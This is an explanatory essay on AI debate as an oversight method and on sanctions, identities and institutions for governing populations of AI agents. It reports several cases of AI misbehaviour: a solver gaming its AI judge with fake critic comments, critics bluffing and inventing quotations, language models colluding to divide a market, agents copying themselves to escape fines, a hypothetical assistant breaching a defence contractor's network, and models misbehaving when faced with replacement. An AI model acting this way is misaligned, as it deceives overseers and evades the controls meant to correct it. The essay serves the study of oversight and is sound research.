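The claimant now has to defend the statement that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and declares the challenger the winner. For a range of a billion numbers, thirty splits would be enough. If the claimant had said 25, it could have given a true count for every range, and the challenger would have lost. A claimant that expects a competent challenger therefore does best by giving the right number at the start.

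Debate can narrow messy questions in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate about a large change to a program. The challenger says that one function returns a wrong value, and the claimant traces the function step by step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

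### What a weak judge could settle

Irving and colleagues compare debate with the classes that computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. They replace the human judge with a fast program H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If H works alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent proposes a solution x and H only checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, such as very large sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is easy even if finding one is hard. If a second agent can respond with an objection y, the first agent wins on question q when

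there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

The first agent needs an answer that survives every objection. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is working out how to play a board game perfectly when the number of moves is limited.

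Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so that the challenger always knows where the error is. A real challenger could find the error in a count of the primes up to 100, but no known method could count the primes up to a number with a hundred digits.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that was given only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. That fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest debater could change its answer during the debate.

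### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several faults in the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no remedy for it.

Prime numbers provide an example here too. Suppose a number is the product of two different, very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest claimant says that the number is prime. One of the two factors must be smaller than the number's square root, so the claimant splits the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The challenger knows that one of these ten statements is false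 but has to guess which one. If the chosen range is split into ten again in each of two more rounds, the challenger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right all three times.

In this case the challenger could ask the judge to run the quick test. But the challenger's reason for doubt may be something the judge can't check, such as a pattern learned from millions of examples. The judge then sees a detailed argument in which the opponent can't find a mistake, and a correct argument would look the same.

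*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if its opponent can use exponentially many. The claimant writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger can stop it at any step, and the judge examines only that step. This avoids obfuscation, but the argument may be extremely long. For the program above, the claimant would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

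The judge can also have a lot of work to do when steps depend on uncertain human judgements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces the rule for this case, in which the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples to settle one challenge. Here d is 150K, and K measures how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. At K = 1, that is about 20 million samples. Proofs often use looser constants than practice needs, but "a fixed number of human judgements" does not necessarily mean a few.

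### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the challenger, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It breaks that subclaim up in turn, and the process repeats until human judgement settles the last one. At each level, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

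In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can treat exactly one range as containing a factor, with each range equally likely. This is consistent with its estimate that the number isn't prime, and it gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90 per cent. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error is at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw that it can't locate.

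However, this method also lets an estimator cast doubt on a good argument by lowering many probabilities slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of the 400 at random would remove the majority. Each favourable study would then have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten subclaims and needs all of them to be true, ρ is 10, because a 1 in 10 chance of error in each could make the conclusion certainly false.

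The main theorem shows that if an honest prover has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of levels. It also shows that against a dishonest prover, some estimator with limited extra computing power can hold the average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This upper bound doesn't require stability, so the protocol may reject a correct argument but should not reward false ones on average.

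A prover that commits to its strategy first, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as it can, should therefore answer correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, or 95 per cent when ε = 0.01. But for that value of ε, with ρ = 4 and three levels, the theorem requires a suitable argument for all but about one question in 25,600.

Training also needs fewer debates when the argument is stable. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, random challenges would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, the prover-estimator method needs about 64 debates to give a useful signal. However, the bound on the estimator's computing power contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The method saves the most debates on stable arguments with many subclaims, where the estimator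 may also need the most computing power.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that training finds such an estimator. An error in the original definition of stability made the first proof fail. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. For mathematical arguments, which often depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker and keeping debate for less exact claims.

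A debater can pursue a hidden purpose even when the debate reaches the right verdict. For example, a heating adviser could win an argument about running costs using only true statements, but choose ones that also make the homeowner afraid of power cuts. Holland and colleagues analyse this problem in the 2023 protocol, where the claimant reports probabilities. Small distortions in those reports don't change who wins, but the information they convey about another matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for distortions that persist over several rounds reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

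### Early experiments

Most early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, usually a story that only they could read. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in 2022, while debate in 2023 helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

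In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that judges did better still when the debaters were optimised to persuade. A second study that year, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks where the debaters had no private information. Debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone on those tasks, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

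Debate outperformed consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these studies assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, so consultancy is a weak baseline.

In a later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without training helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but all four games did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger.

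### Training with a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge gives the scores used to train a model. The model often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its work, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether adding a critic would prevent this.

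Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

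In the baseline, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or a critic's, and was doing so in about 90 per cent of cases by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With a real critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the baseline's peak.

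Two percentage points is a small gain. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. One early response included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is some evidence that rewards can overcome a bad disposition, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to overcome than a goal that a model acquired in training. The solver also recovered without a critic, so debate alone doesn't explain the recovery.

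The critic's behaviour was less encouraging, because the reward taught it to attack correct solutions even though the researchers had told it to confirm them. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

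When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge much more accurate, nearly matching the normal judge without a reply. Similar work by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also found that solvers became more accurate while critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

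In one version of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to make the judge agree. This is one of the more worrying results, because the central claim about debate requires an honest debater to persuade the judge as well as find the error. Mathematics should also be a favourable case for debate, since every problem had a definite answer.

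### How good are the judges?

Carro and colleagues tested human and AI judges on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example, that supersonic airliners never existed.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate therefore helped people correct mistakes, but their final accuracy was only 7.6 points above random guessing. Combining the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

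AI judges gave mixed results. With no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite significant, and three other leading models showed no significant change.

Panels of AI judges could make matters worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. A panel of different models is therefore probably better than a larger panel of copies.

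In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories and altered one side's speeches to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated early impressions. Across 369 human judges, these rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No trick had a significant effect by itself.

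That paper's title overstates its evidence. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. The experiment shows that rhetoric in a debate can sway people, but not that it would still sway them after a competent reply.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

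*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June) provides evidence about human judges from outside debate. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

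The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than that. In a later study, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

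Much of the AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human speed and length, their lead over debaters who had practised against them disappeared.

These results are worrying for anyone who must judge an AI's case without help. But each conversation had one persuader and no opponent, so it resembled consultancy more than debate. The study also measured how much people changed their views on policies, not whether their views became more accurate. It therefore can't show whether a liar would beat an equally skilled honest opponent. That opponent could make as many factual claims as the liar and challenge the false ones, and a word limit would restrain both sides.

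The 2024 result from Khan and colleagues is more relevant, because in that study more persuasive debaters on both sides made judges *more* accurate. But those debaters were arguing about a story whose text contained a definite answer. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters were also equally skilled, but there was no hidden text to settle the matter, and judges did only a little better than chance. On a question that nobody can settle yet, such as which pension to choose, two equally skilled debaters might make equally convincing cases.

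## Rules, sanctions and identities for populations of agents

In debate and peer scoring, one designer chooses the agents, trains them and decides what to reward. Agents in commercial use, however, will often deal with agents that others own. A homeowner's assistant might collect quotes from forty heating companies' advisers, hire one firm's agent to estimate heat loss from photographs, and book an installer through another firm's agent. No single designer can train all of these agents, but somebody can still set the rules of the market where they meet and the penalties for breaking them.

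### General ability in groups of agents

Most alignment methods assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will arrive as a single system that its developer can test before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind question this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

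In one example, an agent takes a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

The argument for the hypothesis is mainly economic. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and standard communication protocols make the specialists easy to combine. The change could come suddenly if somebody released a better program for dividing up tasks. It could also go unnoticed, because nobody would have built or tested the group as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems that none of their members could solve alone.

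This explains why cheap specialists might be common, but not why a group of them would reach general ability before a single model does. A developer that wants general ability can pay for one large model instead. The case for governing groups of agents doesn't depend on the hypothesis, though, because agents with narrow skills can also defraud people or fix prices.

### A market with gates

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside a sandbox, a controlled market whose connections to the internet, banks and critical infrastructure pass through monitored gates. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside law and regulation. They expect every layer to fail sometimes and hope the layers will fail for different reasons.

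Several of the market rules set prices. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, so agents would pay a high fee to add an entry that is 95 per cent redundant and a low fee to add something new. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may lose business to a careless one. The proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets careful agents charge more, though Tomašev and colleagues admit that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

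Other rules would limit the damage. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity surged. A tamper-proof log would let investigators trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

The gates are a weak point because the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and a dangerous agent could escape through any channel that allows this. People could approve each important action, but if the agents made 10,000 requests a day and each took a minute to review, this would occupy about 21 people full-time. A capable agent could also send more requests or learn which ones reviewers approve without careful checking.

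Tomašev and colleagues also require every agent in the market to be individually aligned, so their case for incentives is only that good rules reduce the harm from whatever misalignment remains. They describe many of their measures as undeveloped in practice.

### When a sanction deters

A bolder proposal comes from Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, who present their framework as an answer to the DeepMind paper. They argue that agents may keep any goals they like, including a preference for deceiving people, as long as misbehaviour doesn't pay. An institution subtracts a sanction S from the agent's utility u whenever the agent takes a forbidden action a:

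new utility = u(a) − S(a).

If the sanction S is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking the rules while the others obey, everyone obeying is a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the most an agent could gain is 100 and the sanction is 120, a violator ends up at least 20 worse off.

That calculation assumes that the institution catches every violation. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in a companion paper, which shares the title *Institutional AI*. If p is the probability of catching a violation and g is what the violation is worth, deterrence requires that

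pS ≥ g.

Suppose a violation is worth 100 to an agent and monitors catch one in five. A sanction of 120 reduces the violator's gain by only 24 on average, so breaking the rules is still worthwhile. To deter the violation, the sanction has to exceed 100/0.2, or 500. An agent with only 300 at stake can't lose that much. Its average loss is 60, so it still comes out 40 ahead.

The designer could deter this agent by catching more than one violation in three. She could also require it to post a bond of more than 500 before taking the job, but that would shut out honest agents that can't afford one.

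Deterrence is harder still if the institution also punishes innocent agents with probability f, because obeying the rules then carries a risk too. Only the difference between the two probabilities deters agents, so the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ g. No sanction is large enough if the institution is as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty. With f at 5 per cent, the sanction in the example has to be at least 667.

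Pierucci and colleagues represent the institution as a governance graph, a public diagram of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. In a simple version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Violations move it towards suspension, and good behaviour moves it back. A monitoring program called the Oracle checks public records for violations, and another program, the Controller, applies the sanctions.

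Pierucci and colleagues draw on a distinction between norms and rules from the study of human institutions. A norm states who must do what and when, while a rule also sets a sanction for breaking it. People often follow norms without the threat of a sanction because of conscience or concern for what others think. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI systems have reliable equivalents of these motives, so their institution relies entirely on formal sanctions.

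Pierucci and colleagues also claim that checking an institution is much easier than checking agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together even if each agent behaves well alone. They argue that people need to verify the graph only once, however many agents join. But verifying it includes confirming that the sanctions exceed the gains from violations, and those gains depend on what the agents can do. If a new agent discovers a violation worth 1,000, a sanction designed for violations worth 100 will no longer be enough, and somebody will have to check the institution again. The equilibrium argument also covers only agents that break the rules alone, so pairs that break them together remain a concern.

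### Language models in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea on language models in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The market had two firms, each making two products. The experiment followed a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which language models divided such a market between them without being told to.

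In the 2024 study, firms had a financial incentive to divide the market. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. In the competitive equilibrium, a firm makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, both sell for about 63, and it earns a profit of about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800, while buyers pay more and get fewer units.

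A firm could earn another 200 in one round by also making 20 units of its rival's product. The division therefore lasts only if the firms care about later rounds, when the rival could retaliate.

In the new experiment, each firm was a language model under instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The models saw recent quantities, prices and profits and kept notes between rounds, but they could not send each other messages. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition:

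- With no rules, the models simply pursued profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt banned coordinating on quantities, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might monitor the firms' decisions.
- With sanctions, the Oracle checked the public figures every round. The Controller issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and in some cases suspended a firm.

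The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both figures with the competitive equilibrium and converted them to a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all pairings | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
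| Average score, Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The written prohibition alone did not work reliably. Scores fell for Grok-4 Fast and rose for GPT-5 Mini, but chance could explain much of both changes because each cell had 15 runs. Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings.

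It is less clear that the fines themselves made the difference. In the sanctions condition, each firm received a notice of its current standing every round. Notices to firms under review or paying fines also included an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a count of their rounds of good behaviour. The written prohibition never changed and gave no such feedback. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

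The score also has a weakness, because it measures specialisation and market dominance, which were among the signs of collusion that the Oracle looked for. A firm could lower its score by learning to avoid the Oracle's triggers, whether or not buyers got a better deal. Total profits were 16 per cent lower with sanctions than with no rules, but fines account for some of the difference.

The fines were large enough to deter a firm that understood them. With the 2024 parameters, dividing the market adds about 356 to a firm's profit each round, while the lowest fine, 35 per cent, takes 630. That fine is enough if the Oracle catches the firm at least 57 per cent of the time, and a fine of 100 per cent is enough at 20 per cent. But the Controller issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Firms that had calculated the risk would have paid far fewer fines. The models seem to have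 adjusted after they were penalised, which is unsurprising because the notice to firms under review mentioned penalties without giving their size. Learning from penalties is acceptable in a repeated market, but it doesn't protect against a first violation that does irreversible harm.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret, as financial auditors do, whereas the governance graph is entirely public so that anyone can check it. An institution could publish its prohibitions and penalties but vary its checks unpredictably. Agents would then know the penalties they faced, but someone outside the institution would have to confirm that it applied the secret checks fairly.

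### Agents that copy themselves

Fines and bans work on people partly because people can't easily change their identity, but a software agent can run many copies of itself, delete them and start again under a new name.

Suppose monitors detect one violation in five, and an agent has 600 at stake, enough to deter it from a violation worth 100. The agent can instead start a copy that owns nothing and have the copy commit the violation. If monitors catch and delete the copy, the original loses only the 1 or so needed to replace it. The expected loss falls to about 0.2, while the violation still brings in 100. The original keeps its 600 and continues to pursue the goal it shares with the copy.

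Reputation has the same weakness, because a good record deters misconduct only to the extent that a new one is expensive to build. If newcomers earn 10 less per job for their first 30 jobs, an agent that discards a bad record loses 300, which is again too little. A longer wait for full pay would increase that loss, but honest newcomers would bear it too. An agent could also create dozens of identities that recommend one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues call for reputation systems that resist such attacks but don't design one.

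An agent might also act under another agent's name. The institution would then catch fewer of the guilty (lower p) and punish more of the innocent (higher f), and both changes would weaken deterrence.

### Which AI did it, and who answers for it

Brin's call for individual AIs to have registered identities assumed that people could tell where one AI ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how difficult this may be with a story set in 2030. A person lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the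 agent whose name appears in the logs.

The assistant and its copies might count as one AI or as 18, and the other models could be separate agents or parts of the same one. Arbel and colleagues divide this problem into thin and thick identification.

Thin identification connects each action to a responsible person or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. In the DeepMind proposal's version, each agent, and any agent it creates, would have an unforgeable cryptographic identifier that the market links to its verified legal owner. An agent would then not easily escape a fine by creating a copy with no assets, because the owner would have to pay.

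An AI agent's owner may be bankrupt, dead or in another country. Even a careful, solvent owner can't foresee everything an agent will do, and watching every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a shop employee who commits murder at work. It may be right to hold the employer liable if it chose or supervised the employee badly, but the law also punishes the employee, who knows the plan and can prevent the crime by not committing it.

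Punishing an AI requires thick identification, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with its own stable and coherent goals. Otherwise the penalty may fall on something whose loss doesn't hinder the goals that led to the violation. Arbel and colleagues stress that this argument is practical and doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. It would work as follows:

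1. The owners give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to a fixed amount.
3. The law recognises a contract or payment as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate, which also makes the owners traceable.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its own property. The owners may also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

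Nobody has to decide in advance how many AI systems an A-corp contains. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and the A-corp would own both. Its manager would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and to keep checking on them. A-corps whose managers choose badly would waste their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, and to avoid causing harm because paying damages would leave them with less to spend on those goals.

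This is a clever way around the counting problem, but an A-corp can lose only what it owns. One with assets of 300 would be undeterred, like the agent in the earlier example. Its managers would also have a reason to put risky work into a second A-corp with few assets, as people do with shell companies. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Regulators could require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry insurance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest insurance for agents, with premiums that rise with the risk of the task.

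The certificate helps most with contracts and payments, since nobody can make those on the A-corp's behalf without it. An AI system that breaks into a network doesn't need to show a certificate, so investigators would have to trace the computing power it used and find out who paid for it. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption will not be enough and that governments will need to require A-corps, using access to computing power and the American market as leverage. This could work for AI systems that rent computers from large providers, but would be much harder to apply to those running on private or stolen machines.

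### Who polices the institution

The main objection to all these schemes is that somebody has to write the rules, judge cases and impose penalties. Agents that stand to lose from honest enforcement have a reason to corrupt whoever does these jobs.

The Cournot experiment largely avoided this problem. The researchers wrote the rules, and the Oracle was a simple program that compared production figures with fixed thresholds. It had no goals, and the firms couldn't argue with it. Production figures can show that firms have divided a market, but there is no similar figure for detecting a misleading heating report.

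Tomašev and colleagues expect more complex tasks to need AI judges, which they say independent bodies should supply and test. The institution then depends on at least one AI system whose judgement people can trust, although incentives were supposed to make that unnecessary. This is still a smaller requirement than aligning every agent, because a judge has a narrow job and people can test it on cases with known answers. But a judge is also a valuable target. If it rules on 1,000 violations worth 100 each, corrupting it could be worth 100,000.

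Tomašev and colleagues raise the same worry about the enforcement system as a whole. Powerful people, or a group of agents, could take it over and then disable it or use it against their rivals. A central authority makes enforcement easier but also gives attackers a single target.

The usual reply is to divide power, as constitutions do. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result, and proposes giving these powers to three separate branches. Legislation sets the terms and limits of the task, execution does the work, and adjudication checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. For example, one body might permit a homeowner's agent to spend up to £8,000 with approved heating installers. The agent would negotiate the contract, and a separate verifier would check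 it before any payment. To overcharge the homeowner, the agent would have to mislead the verifier as well as break its instructions.

Ruan's paper is weak evidence that such a system would work. It is a NetX Foundation working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it proposes the foundation's own blockchain and token as the platform. Its main case study, on payments between countries, describes a design rather than a trial.

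The principle is sound only if the branches are independent in practice. If all three run on copies of one model, an argument that misleads the agent doing the work may also mislead the verifier. If one company owns the computers, it can overrule all three branches by switching them off. In Ruan's design, disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that operates through a blockchain. Ruan acknowledges that explaining when everyone involved would accept such a body's decisions will take more theoretical work.

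## What incentive schemes still require of each agent

A fine of 500 deters an agent only if the agent would give something up to keep the 500. Peer scoring, coupled rewards and sanctions all depend on this. Centuries of experience suggest that people and companies respond to rewards and penalties roughly this way, but AI systems might not.

### Kolt's objection

Lawyers and economists have long studied how to get one party to act faithfully for another. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks how much of this knowledge applies to AI. The usual method relies on the agent's self-interest. For example, a manager gets a share of the firm's profits and pays a penalty for breaking a duty. Kolt argues that AI agents may have no self-interest to which such incentives could appeal, and quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money".

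A developer could try to build the missing self-interest into an agent, but Kolt thinks this could make misalignment worse. Suppose a heating adviser kept a share of every sale and spent it on computing time. The developer would have given it a reason to avoid fines, but also a reason to accept a commission from a boiler company, which is the conflict of interest the fines were meant to control.

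Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents mostly cause harm through disloyalty, but AI agents often cause it through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. A penalty for wrong answers might teach such an agent to pass unfamiliar questions to a person, but only if it can recognize them.

Fines work best on agents with goals beyond their assigned task. As the proposal for A-corps assumes, an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to protect its money and computing power, while an agent that only wants to finish its current task has much less to lose. Agents with broader goals also most need deterring, but few developers would want to create more of them.

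Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite view in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, arguing that the economics of delegation applies whenever an agent knows things its supervisor doesn't and has different goals. The first condition is easy to meet because each agent works from text its supervisor may never see, and nobody can simply read a goal off its parameters. For the second, they cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

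That is some evidence that models can act on goals of their own, but it doesn't show that they will respond to whatever reward a designer offers. Rauba and colleagues illustrate their case with a gold miner who shirks on a fixed wage but works hard for a bonus. The bonus works because the miner wants it, and Kolt doubts that an AI agent would want one.

### Three meanings of "preference"

Bergemann and colleagues reply to this kind of doubt by comparing the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise money without knowing how bidders' brains work. They offer three readings of the claim that an AI system has preferences:

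- On the literal reading, a system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced.
- On the metaphorical reading, "preferences" is shorthand for a stable pattern of choices. If a system chooses consistently enough, it behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, whatever is going on inside it.
- On the normative reading, preferences are a standard that capable agents should come to meet because inconsistency is expensive. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps it holds what it started with and has less money.

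The metaphorical reading answers part of Kolt's objection, because a stable pattern of choices doesn't require self-interest. But for incentives to work, the agent must also give the designer's rewards some weight against its other preferences. An adviser that always recommends the cheapest heating system would pass every test of consistency, but it would still recommend that system if the designer offered it 5,000 points for recommending a heat pump.

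The normative reading is a prediction about future systems. Competition may well weed out agents that waste money by trading in circles, but it could do so without making the survivors care about the penalties a designer can impose.

### How models respond to stakes

The evidence for consistency is fairly good. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT models' choices about dividing a budget often passed economists' standard tests. They also cite Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models' choices between pairs of outcomes were less likely to form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and fitted a utility function better.

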